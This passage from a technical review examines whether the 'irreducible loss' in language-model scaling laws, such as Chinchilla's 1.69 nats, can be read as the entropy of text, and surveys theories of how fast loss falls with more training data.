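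Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance d and calculated the mutual information, the number of bits that one character gives about the other. In the web pages, it falls steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then very slowly, roughly as d^−0.12, out to thousands of characters. At that rate, a tenfold increase in distance reduces it by only about a quarter. On Wikipedia, the values are smaller and seem to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

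Two passages 5,000 characters apart can be correlated without one directly affecting the other. The correlation can pass through the text between them, or both passages can depend on something they share, such as the topic or the page layout. For example, distant characters can be correlated because they are on a page full of capitals or numerals. The researchers argue that the falling loss is stronger evidence of direct long-range effects. If nothing beyond some distance R directly affected the next character, H_n would be constant for every n greater than R, and they see no such R up to nearly 10,000.

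They also consider an explanation closer to the Santa Fe processes. The whole page may depend on a hidden variable, which the model identifies more and more precisely as it reads. H_n would then level off once the variable was known. Web text shows no plateau yet, so the uncertainty left at that point would have to be below half a bit per character.

The argument is weaker for web pages because the test strings start within 100 characters of the top of the page, so a long context always means a late position. If the later parts of long pages contain more lists, comments and repeated notices, they would be easier to predict with any amount of context. Comparing long and short contexts for the same passages would separate the effect of context from the effect of position. The loss also falls with longer context on Wikipedia, where this problem is smaller because the researchers cut long articles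 into several strings, many of which begin mid-article.

### Falling entropy or falling error?

All these curves plot loss, which is the entropy of the text plus the model's error. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, object that the models were trained on one collection of text and tested on another. With unlimited training, a model's loss on text like its training data would approach the entropy of that text, but there is no reason to expect this on a different collection.

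The objection matters most for the shape of the curve. Suppose H_n for web pages levels off at 0.4 bits after 1,000 characters. A model trained on a different mixture of pages starts with inaccurate probabilities and corrects them as it processes more text, so its loss could keep falling for another 9,000 characters after the entropy has leveled off. The argument about the distance R holds for an ideal predictor, but not for a model that is still adjusting to the text.

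There are two partial replies. Scheibner and colleagues trained one model themselves, on data they describe as a filtered subset of C4, and its loss on C4 declines in much the same way, only a little more slowly. They also found that, during training, its loss at short contexts came close to its final value early on, while its loss at long contexts improved much more gradually. Models may therefore be further from ideal at long contexts, in which case the true H_n falls faster than the curves do. The errors could go in either direction. Despite the objection, the best of these losses is still an upper bound on H_n, provided that the models had not already seen the test pages.

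Cagnetta and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training models from scratch and testing them on the same collections of text, machine-written children's stories and Wikipedia articles. As they increase the training data, the losses at short contexts settle on a common curve for each collection, with little difference between types of network. This is better evidence that the curve is a property of the text. The curve falls as a power law, and they use its exponent γ to predict how fast loss declines with more data. But their measurements reach only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Existing studies have either a close match between training and test text or a long context, but none has both at the scale of a whole book.

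### Repetition in novels and in machine-written stories

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using model-written texts to make up for the shortage of long ones. It compares stories by four GPT models with Project Gutenberg books of matching length, with 100 texts in each group. The lengths range from about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 to 600,000 for GPT-5.

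The method counts repeated strings. "Banana" contains five two-letter strings (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct, so there are two repeats. Tanaka-Ishii uses the number of repeats at each length m to estimate how many different strings of that length the text effectively draws on. The logarithm of this estimate grows in proportion to m for coin flips, but only as about m^0.4 for the human texts. The average exponent is about the same for short and long books. For the GPT stories, the exponent is 0.35 for GPT-3.5, 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.51 for GPT-5 mini and 0.49 for GPT-5. In stories by the two newest models, variety therefore increases faster with string length than in human writing, and the stories reuse less of their earlier wording. These stories also resemble one another more than the human texts do.

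An exponent below 1 isn't evidence of a zero entropy rate, even though it looks like support for Hilberg. Tanaka-Ishii's fitted formula has no term proportional to m, because one could not be separated reliably over such short strings. In one novel of 587,000 characters, no string longer than about 60 characters repeats. A formula based on a power of log m often fits as well or better, and it fits better for 66 of the 100 longest human texts but only 33 of the 100 shortest. It would mean even slower growth than Hilberg's. Tanaka-Ishii considers it an open question whether the entropy rate is positive and says that the method does not estimate the rate.

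The cause of the gap is also uncertain. After learning to predict text, the GPT models were trained further as assistants, and each wrote its story in twenty parts in response to a single instruction. Either could change the pattern of repetition even if the models predict human prose well. Still, the difference makes machine-written novels a poor substitute for human ones in measuring H_n at long range.

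### A floor for each context length

If unpredictability (H_n) is still falling at 10,000 characters of context, any figure for the entropy of English is incomplete without the context length, even for a single kind of text. A loss of 0.6 bits per character might be close to the best possible with 1,000 characters of context and far from it with a million. Shannon's result is for 100 characters of context, so it should be compared with other results at that length. Judging a model that reads whole books requires an estimate of the lowest possible loss with that much context.

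A test usually averages over all positions in a window, so the lowest attainable average depends on the window's length. Lengthening the window from 10,000 to a million characters reduces that average only from 0.54 to 0.50 bits for the made-up curve that levels off at 0.5 bits, but from 0.30 to 0.10 bits for the one that goes to zero. In the second case, a model with the longer window could get a lower average than is possible with the shorter one, even if it predicted no better than models with the shorter window at any context length they shared.

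## What does the irreducible loss in a scaling law stand for?

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use the curve to predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train as a test. Most of these formulas now include a constant, the irreducible loss E, which is the loss the formula predicts for unlimited model size and data.

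The irreducible loss, E, is a rough estimate of the lowest average loss that one kind of model would reach on one mixture of text, divided into tokens in one particular way. This is narrower than the entropy of text, the floor that people have been trying to measure since Shannon, but many papers equate the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, gives E as 1.69 nats per token and describes it as "corresponding to the entropy of natural text".

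### Power laws without a floor

The first widely used scaling laws had no constant. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). With enough data, the loss in nats per token followed

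L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, however large the model already is. The formula gives 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and approaches zero beyond that. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this was impossible, since text has some entropy, but they saw no sign of levelling off in their data.

They did guess where it might happen. One of their trends related loss to computing power, and another to the amount of training data. If compute, C, is spent in the most efficient way they found, the amount of data grows slowly, so the lowest loss attainable with that data falls only as C^−0.03. The loss on their compute trend falls faster, as C^−0.05, and eventually drops below that limit, so at least one of the trends must fail by then. They estimated that the trends cross at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss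 of 1.7 nats per token, and conjectured that this loss might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

They also called these numbers highly uncertain, with good reason, since the rounded constants printed in the paper make the two lines cross at about ten times as much compute and at 1.5 nats. Other researchers published a value of 1.69 two years later, but its closeness to the guess is probably a coincidence, because it came from a different collection of text and a different tokenizer.

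### Adding a constant

Later in 2020 an overlapping team at OpenAI fitted curves to models of images, video and mathematics problems. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that these losses do bend towards a floor, and added a constant:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the model size or the compute. They used the identity loss = entropy + divergence to interpret the formula's constant as the entropy and its shrinking term as the divergence. They stated that this interpretation assumes an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the data exactly.

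Their best case was a set of photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The fitted constant was 602 nats per image, and models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. A separate fit, using the amount of data instead of compute, gave 599. When the measured losses are within about 1% of the fitted constant, the extrapolation is unlikely to be far off.

They fitted no constant for language. They wrote that they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of its entropy, even with the losses of GPT-3, then their largest language model.

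Their mathematics results show that a fitted constant can measure something other than entropy. The models answered computer-generated problems, and only the answers counted towards the loss. Each question determines its answer, so the answer's entropy given the question is zero. Yet on test problems harder than those in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token when they varied model size and half that, 0.14, when they varied compute. They expected some loss to remain on such problems however well a model learned the training set, so the constant here measures a failure to generalise.

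### The Chinchilla formula

The figure of 1.69 comes from the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

where D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

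1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The first term is meant to be the loss of an ideal predictor. The second is the penalty for having only 70 billion parameters, which would remain even if training were perfect. The third is the penalty for stopping after a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. According to the formula, doubling Chinchilla's data would lower its loss by about 0.03 nats, and doubling its parameters by about 0.02. Unlimited amounts of both would lower it by 0.25 nats, leaving 87% of the loss.

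### The refit

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI found that these constants did not fit the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published chart. The chart showed each model as a coloured dot, and they converted the colours back into losses with an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five models with extremely little data for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

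L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

The original had two mistakes. The larger one was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained a value of 0.2849 for α_D, which appears in the comments of the paper's source file, but the paper gives it as 0.28. For 100 billion tokens, this makes the data term 13% too large. The other mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. That made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper reported very narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

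The table compares the two fits, using the unrounded constants for the original.

| Parameters | Tokens | Original fit (nats per token) | Refit (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

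In the first three rows, which are within the range of the experiments, the fits differ by at most 0.02 nats. Their floors differ by 0.12 nats. That is large compared with the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor, which is 0.23 nats under the original constants and 0.16 under the refit.

The mistakes also affected later work. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared the best model size for a fixed budget on two collections of text. The original formula gave 40 billion parameters for DeepMind's collection, while a different method gave 73 billion for the C4 web pages. With the refitted constants, the formula gives about 72 billion for DeepMind's collection, so most of the apparent difference came from the faulty fit.

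The Chinchilla paper's practical advice, to increase model size and data at about the same rate, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters by finding where the loss is lowest for a given compute budget. E is the same for every model, so it does not affect that ratio, and the success of the advice is not evidence that E is right. The formula can give the right model size even if E is far too high or too low, provided that the other two terms are accurate.

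### Why the data say so little about E

The size of the reducible loss depends on which floor one subtracts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the one-variable law as

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

so that the exponent α is the slope of a straight line. But only L is measured. Subtracting a higher floor leaves a smaller remainder, which shrinks by a larger factor over the same range and so gives a steeper slope. A fit can therefore trade a higher floor for a larger exponent with little effect on the predictions where there are data.

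Suppose the measured losses follow 1.7 + 1.2/C^0.15 exactly, with C counted in multiples of the smallest budget. Someone who believes the floor is 1.8 can fit the same losses with 1.8 + 1.11/C^0.175.

| Compute | Floor 1.7, exponent 0.15 | Floor 1.8, exponent 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Unlimited | 1.70 | 1.80 |

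Over a thousandfold range of compute, the curves differ by at most 0.01 nats, which is about the accuracy of the losses recovered from the Chinchilla chart. But the second curve reaches a loss of 1.9 at six times the compute of the first, and it never goes below 1.8.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for this problem in four real sets of training runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, then searched for other values that fitted at least as well. They compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves at 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the two curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the usual method left fitting errors between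 2% and 180% above the minimum. In a simpler example with made-up data, they considered only fits within 1% of the best possible fit, and the factor was still 75.

That example also shows that a fit can include a floor when the true curve has none. The ten made-up losses came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, with 2% noise. At 300 times the largest budget, the true curve has a loss of 0.05, but all the near-best fits of the usual formula put it between 0.12 and 0.24. The formula can describe the drop in the exponent only by including a floor well above zero. A positive E therefore shows that progress slowed within the range of the data, but the slowing need not end at a floor.

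The standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E does not cover this risk. They obtained it by refitting the formula to thousands of random resamples of the same models, which shows how much E varies between samples if the formula is right. There are signs that the formula isn't quite right. It implies that the best model size is an exact power of the compute budget, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best size grows more slowly at larger budgets, and left this for future work. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits the full Chinchilla data well, but when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

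Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identify one cause. In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a small model as for a large one. In their measurements, larger models usually gain more. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. They tested both formulas on runs larger than any used in the fit. On their own models, the average error fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.7% with the more general one, but on another team's models it hardly changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%. An error of 5% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.1 nats, nearly as much as the difference between the original E and the refitted one. Both formulas have a term called E, but a value from one can't simply be used in the other, because E is fitted to the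 same losses alongside different penalty terms.

### What else the constant contains

Even a perfect fit would give a floor that depends on the conditions of the experiment, including the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the scale constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and so have no fundamental meaning, and the same is true of E. The Chinchilla team used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues used 50,257. An E of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits, which would be 0.61 bits per character if the tokens averaged 4 characters and 0.54 if they averaged 4.5.

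E also depends on the context length. In deriving their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues define the ideal predictor as one that sees anywhere from zero tokens to the maximum sequence length, so this part of E is an average of H_n over the training window, not the entropy rate H_∞. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore treat models with different context lengths as having separate loss curves rather than fitting a single floor to all of them.

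The mixture of text may have the largest effect on E. DeepMind's collection, MassiveText, was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% pages from C4, 10% news, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia. Loss varies widely between kinds of text. On a separate public collection, Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code, 0.67 on web pages and 0.87 on film subtitles. On a mixture of half code and half web pages, it would average about 0.50 bits per byte, a quarter less than on web pages alone. Some of the code may have been in Chinchilla's training data, which would lower its loss on code, but the floor for a mixture is still a weighted average of the floors for its parts. Adding more code to the training data therefore lowers E without changing the entropy of English prose.

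E also includes any shortcoming of the models that greater scale would not remove. The formula has one penalty that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. If transformers trained in the usual way would still miss some pattern at unlimited size and with unlimited data, the resulting loss fits neither penalty and is counted in E. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that this can happen. Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens throughout a passage over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. The paper defines E as the entropy of the process that generates the data, but finds a higher E for diffusion models than for ordinary ones. That process has only one entropy, so at least one of the two values must include something else. The comparison is inexact because a diffusion model's training loss is usually only an upper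 bound on surprisal.

Some losses may also look permanent because they fall very slowly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained networks to reconstruct the internal activity of a language model from a small number of features. A large enough network could reconstruct it perfectly, so they expected no irreducible loss, but the curves fitted much better with a constant term for it. They suspect that part of the activity has almost no structure and is extremely slow to learn. When they trained the networks on pure random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activity of similar size.

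With an exponent of 0.04, a network a hundred times larger removes only 17% of the loss. Over the range of a normal experiment, a decline this slow is hard to distinguish from a constant. Text could well contain material that models learn this slowly, such as millions of facts that each appear in only a few documents. A model with enough parameters and data could learn these facts, so the loss they cause is not part of the entropy, but a fit to small models might count most of it as irreducible.

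### Can E be called the entropy of text?

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the irreducible term with the conditional entropy, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. This is correct as a definition, but the constant in a fitted formula does not necessarily have this value.

The loss that a type of model would approach with unlimited scale is an upper bound on the entropy, as is any measured loss on new text. E is only an estimate of that limit, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy. Both the architecture's limits and the patterns that models learn very slowly raise E above the entropy, while a poor fit can raise or lower it. The original Chinchilla estimate of E was probably too low for its own data.

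E is also not a minimum for text in general. In the long-context measurements by Scheibner and colleagues, the loss of small public models on web pages had fallen to about half a bit per character by the end of 10,000 characters. That is slightly below the 0.54 to 0.61 bits per character that an E of 1.69 nats would represent. If 1.69 nats were the entropy of English, those models would have a loss below it. The two figures are compatible because they come from different text, and the lower one was measured at the end of a long context, not averaged over a window.

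More accurately, 1.69 or 1.82 is the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for a transformer with unlimited parameters and training data, on MassiveText with that tokenizer and context length. If a model trained and tested under those conditions had a loss reliably below 1.82, it would refute the refit. According to the original constants, a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would reach a loss of 1.79. Training it would take about 200 times as much compute as training Chinchilla did, and the test would have to use MassiveText, which is private to DeepMind.

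Researchers could check the fitting method more easily. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to the training text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. Researchers could choose that amount, fit the formula with and without the noise, and see whether E rose by that amount. If it didn't, the method would be unreliable for ordinary text too. Even if it did, the method could still be wrong about the part of E that comes from the text, because the test checks only the change in E.

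## What decides how fast loss falls towards its floor?

How quickly loss approaches its floor depends mainly on the exponent α_D in the scaling law. If P is the number of training tokens, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls as 1/P^α_D. Halving it therefore takes 2^(1/α_D) times as much text, which is twice as much for an exponent of 1, 32 times for 0.2 and about 1,000 times for 0.1.

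An exponent of 1 is typical when there is a fixed number of things to learn. For example, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes transformers trained on artificial documents about 16 topics, each with its own fixed word probabilities. The transformers' loss on the last word of a document approaches its floor as 1/P. On real text, loss falls much more slowly. Until recently, the only way to find the exponent was to train models and measure it. Cagnetta and colleagues propose a formula for calculating it from two statistics of the text.

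### How far back a model can look

Suppose the word "dragon" makes "castle" slightly more likely 20 tokens later. A model can learn this only if its training text contains the pair often enough to rule out coincidence. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues take the probability that the two occur n tokens apart and subtract the probability expected if they were unrelated. They arrange the differences in a table and use its largest singular value, which measures the table's strongest pattern, as the correlation at distance n. This correlation falls roughly as n^−β.

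A correlation estimated from P tokens has a sampling error of about 1/√P, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs four times as many people to halve its error. The model can detect the correlation only if n^−β is larger than this error. The greatest usable distance, n*, therefore grows with the amount of text:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is the conditional entropy, which falls towards its limit as H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ. A model that makes full use of the last n* tokens and no use of anything earlier has a loss of H_n*. Its reducible loss is then

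L(P) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

so the exponent α_D is γ/(2β). With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, a hundred times as much text makes correlations a tenth as strong detectable. The usable distance becomes 14 times as long, and the reducible loss falls to 43% of its previous value.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use context once the correlations are detectable. In practice the model uses that context imperfectly, which adds some loss. If this extra loss falls as P^−δ, the formula holds only when δ is greater than γ/(2β). Otherwise the extra loss dominates and the exponent is δ. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models based on word counts, because the number of possible contexts grows rapidly with n.

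Nakaishi (2026) notes in *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド*, a set of slides on the theory, that it remains unexplained why language models learn structure as soon as correlations are visible and why the statistics of language follow power laws. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a partial answer to the second question. It attributes the slow fall in conditional entropy to a reader's remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text. The resulting formula fits most of the long-context curves that Scheibner and colleagues measured, but for the Qwen and Llama models the loss keeps falling where the formula's curve has nearly levelled off.

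### Testing the formula

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on the same machine-written children's stories (TinyStories) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText) they used to measure conditional entropy. They trained models, mostly GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters, on different amounts of each. They also tried larger models where these might help, so that the amount of text was the main constraint. They got β by counting token pairs, and they got γ from the loss at each context length in the model trained on the most text.

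| Text | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

(The measured exponents come from the first eight points on each learning curve.)

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable constants. The evidence is weaker for WikiText, where γ was estimated from only three points because only the shortest contexts had nearly reached their final loss. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger training sets are included, from 0.177–0.195 with five points to 0.149–0.175 with twelve. The researchers expect the formula to break down once the usable distance approaches the longest context a model can read. A floor well above zero would bend the curve in the same way.

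A more demanding test compares the learning curves for different context lengths. According to the theory, a prediction from 20 tokens of context needs 3.4 times as much training text as one from 10 tokens to reach the same stage of learning, and its loss at that stage is 20% lower. Rescaling every curve by the corresponding factors should make them all coincide, and for GPT-2-style models on both collections they nearly do.

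The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories is a partial exception. Its curves line up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula then gives an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss is compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this discrepancy for future work.

They also checked the assumption about fast learning, using GPT-2-style models on TinyStories with contexts of up to 12 tokens. At each length, the loss approached its limit faster than P^−0.185, as the theory requires. They estimated these limits by choosing the values that gave the straightest lines on a logarithmic plot. As with fitting the constant E, setting a limit too high makes the approach look too fast.

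### What it costs to halve the loss

With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text on TinyStories and about 136 times as much on WikiText. Halving it twice on TinyStories takes about 1,800 times as much. Given the margins of error on the exponents, one halving could take 33 to 56 times as much text on TinyStories and 65 to 390 times as much on WikiText.

These estimates of how much more text is needed also depend on the floor. The theory concerns the loss above H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted power laws to the loss itself, as if H_∞ were zero. If the floor were half of the measured loss, for example, the exponent for the remaining half would be twice as large, and halving the reducible loss on TinyStories would take only about 6.5 times as much text.

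The effect can be large in practice. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six open models of different sizes, from the Pythia series, with and without a constant. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent for model size. Published exponents for training data show a similar split:

| Fit | Floor subtracted? | α_D | Text needed to halve the loss above the floor |
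|---|---|---|---|
| Barkeshli and colleagues, web pages | Yes | 0.36 to 0.51 | 4 to 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla data | Yes | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | No | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | No | 0.141 | 136 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, web pages | No | 0.095 | 1,500 times |

(In the last three rows the floor is taken to be zero.)

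The texts, models and context lengths differ too, so the floor may not explain the whole gap. But anyone comparing exponents from different papers should first check whether the fits include a constant.

The predicted and measured exponents agree, but this does not show where the floor is. In the theory, loss falls with more data because the model can use longer contexts. A floor would therefore flatten both the curve of loss against context and the curve of loss against data, making both exponents too low, and they could still match. The figures of 42 and 136 are about right if the entropy rate is close to zero, as Hilberg believed, but too high if it is well above zero.

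### Beyond a few dozen tokens

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their tests as academic in scale and say it is unclear whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. The usable distance in their tests reached only a few tens of tokens.

One reason for doubt is that β need not stay the same. On WikiText, correlations begin to decline at a different rate at about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the decline before that point. On web pages, Scheibner and colleagues found that the information one character gives about another falls only as about d^−0.12 at long distances. Since this information is roughly proportional to the square of a weak correlation, the corresponding β would be about 0.06. If tokens behaved the same way, doubling the training text would extend the usable distance about 300-fold. Detecting distant correlations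 would then no longer limit how fast loss falls, and the exponent would depend on how fast a model learns to use the context it has.

A different kind of network might also make loss fall faster. Cagnetta and colleagues suspect that many deep architectures share the same exponent and differ only in a constant factor. But convolutional networks, which apply what they learn at one position to every other, can outperform transformers on artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure. The researchers take this as a hint that undiscovered architectures or training methods could have larger exponents on real text. A better method can also lower the constant factor without changing the exponent, so the faster fall in frontier models' loss during 2026 does not by itself refute the formula.

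### Rare facts instead of distant words

Rarity, as well as distance, makes text hard to learn. The names of a village and its river may always appear side by side, but a model still needs a huge amount of text to learn the connection if hardly anyone writes about the village.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) starts from word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word falls as a power of k. Under broad conditions, this leads to Heaps' law, which says that the number of different words in a text of t tokens grows as t^b, with b below 1. In the Santa Fe processes, artificial sources that draw on an endless list of facts, the number of different facts grows in the same way, so the rate at which new facts appear falls as 1/t^(1−b). The reducible loss in these processes is proportional to that rate.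 With b = 0.8, for example, there might be about 5 new facts per 100 tokens after a million tokens, 3 after ten million and 2 after a hundred million.

For real text, Dębowski proves a limit instead of an exact exponent. If conditional entropy falls no faster than Hilberg's law with exponent 1 − b, then α_D is at most 1 − b, and α_N, the exponent for model size, is at most (1 − b)/b. With b = 0.8, a value taken from compression experiments, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25. The corresponding exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, 0.095 and 0.076, are well below these limits, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.37 and 0.35, are above them.

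The conflict may come from the estimate of b. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reviews estimates from about 0.57 to 0.95, which vary with the model, the text and the method. These estimates imply a limit on α_D between 0.05 and 0.43, a range too wide to rule out much.

Dębowski notes that the derivation does not need the assumption about correlations between tokens. The two theories are still compatible, because 1 − b corresponds to γ. Dębowski's limit is therefore α_D ≤ γ, and γ/(2β) is below this limit whenever β is greater than 1/2. On TinyStories, the limit would be 0.325 if γ kept the same value far beyond the few tokens over which it was measured. Halving the reducible loss would then take at least 8 times as much text, compared with 42 times for the transformers. The better architectures that Cagnetta and colleagues have in mind could therefore need less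 text than the transformers without breaking Dębowski's limit.

### Skills learned one at a time

An earlier explanation also depends on rarity. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns many separate facts and skills, called quanta, in order of how often each helps with prediction. If the k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss that remains after the model learns the first n quanta is proportional to n^−α.

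If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the size of the model doubles the number of skills, so α_N = α. Doubling the training text adds fewer, because each further skill is rarer and the model needs a minimum number of examples to learn it. This gives α_D = α/(α + 1). The original Chinchilla value of 0.34 for α_N gives a predicted α_D of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an α_D of 0.37, where the formula predicts 0.26, so most of the apparent support for the formula came from faulty constants.

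The mechanism does work in an artificial case. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more frequent than others. Each puzzle required the network to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, mostly starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

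The evidence from language is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. From how loss fell with model size, the researchers expected group size to fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, but they measured −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, the number of parameters needed to halve the reducible loss could grow by a factor of 5 or by a factor of more than 30 million. The expected slope came from a fit that didn't include a floor for the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues' correction would change it to about −1.15, somewhat closer to the measurement.

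Loss on most tokens also fell gradually across several model sizes instead of dropping at a single size. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many skills at once, but they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents from a model in which skills develop gradually and in parallel, so measuring exponents cannot show whether skills are discrete. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although many build on one another.

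### Power laws from random walks

The theories so far all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the text, but Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law in the loss without one in the data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. All the points appear about equally often in these sequences, and only the current point helps to predict the next. The loss of small transformers trained on the sequences still approached its floor as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.75.

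Ordinary sampling error explains part of this. Estimating the probabilities by counting the moves from each point gives an excess loss that falls as 1/P, which is also a power law. It is unclear why the transformers' exponent is 0.75 instead of 1. But a straight line on a logarithmic plot is not enough to show that distant context or rare facts are responsible.

The same researchers then varied how closely the training text resembled real language. They generated the simplest version from the frequencies of word pairs, so the previous token contained all the information useful for predicting the next one. They generated more realistic versions using transformers with one or two layers.

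| Training text | α_D | α_N |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from token pairs | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real web pages | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The exponent for model size halves, while the exponent for data changes much less. This fits poorly with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, since text generated from token pairs offers nothing to learn from longer contexts. The result does not contradict their theory, which allows for a regime in which the exponent is δ, the speed of learning within the available context. But it raises the possibility that much of the improvement on real web pages also came from learning short-range patterns better. The models had contexts of only 50 tokens, which limited how much they could gain from distant words.

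### How to tell the explanations apart

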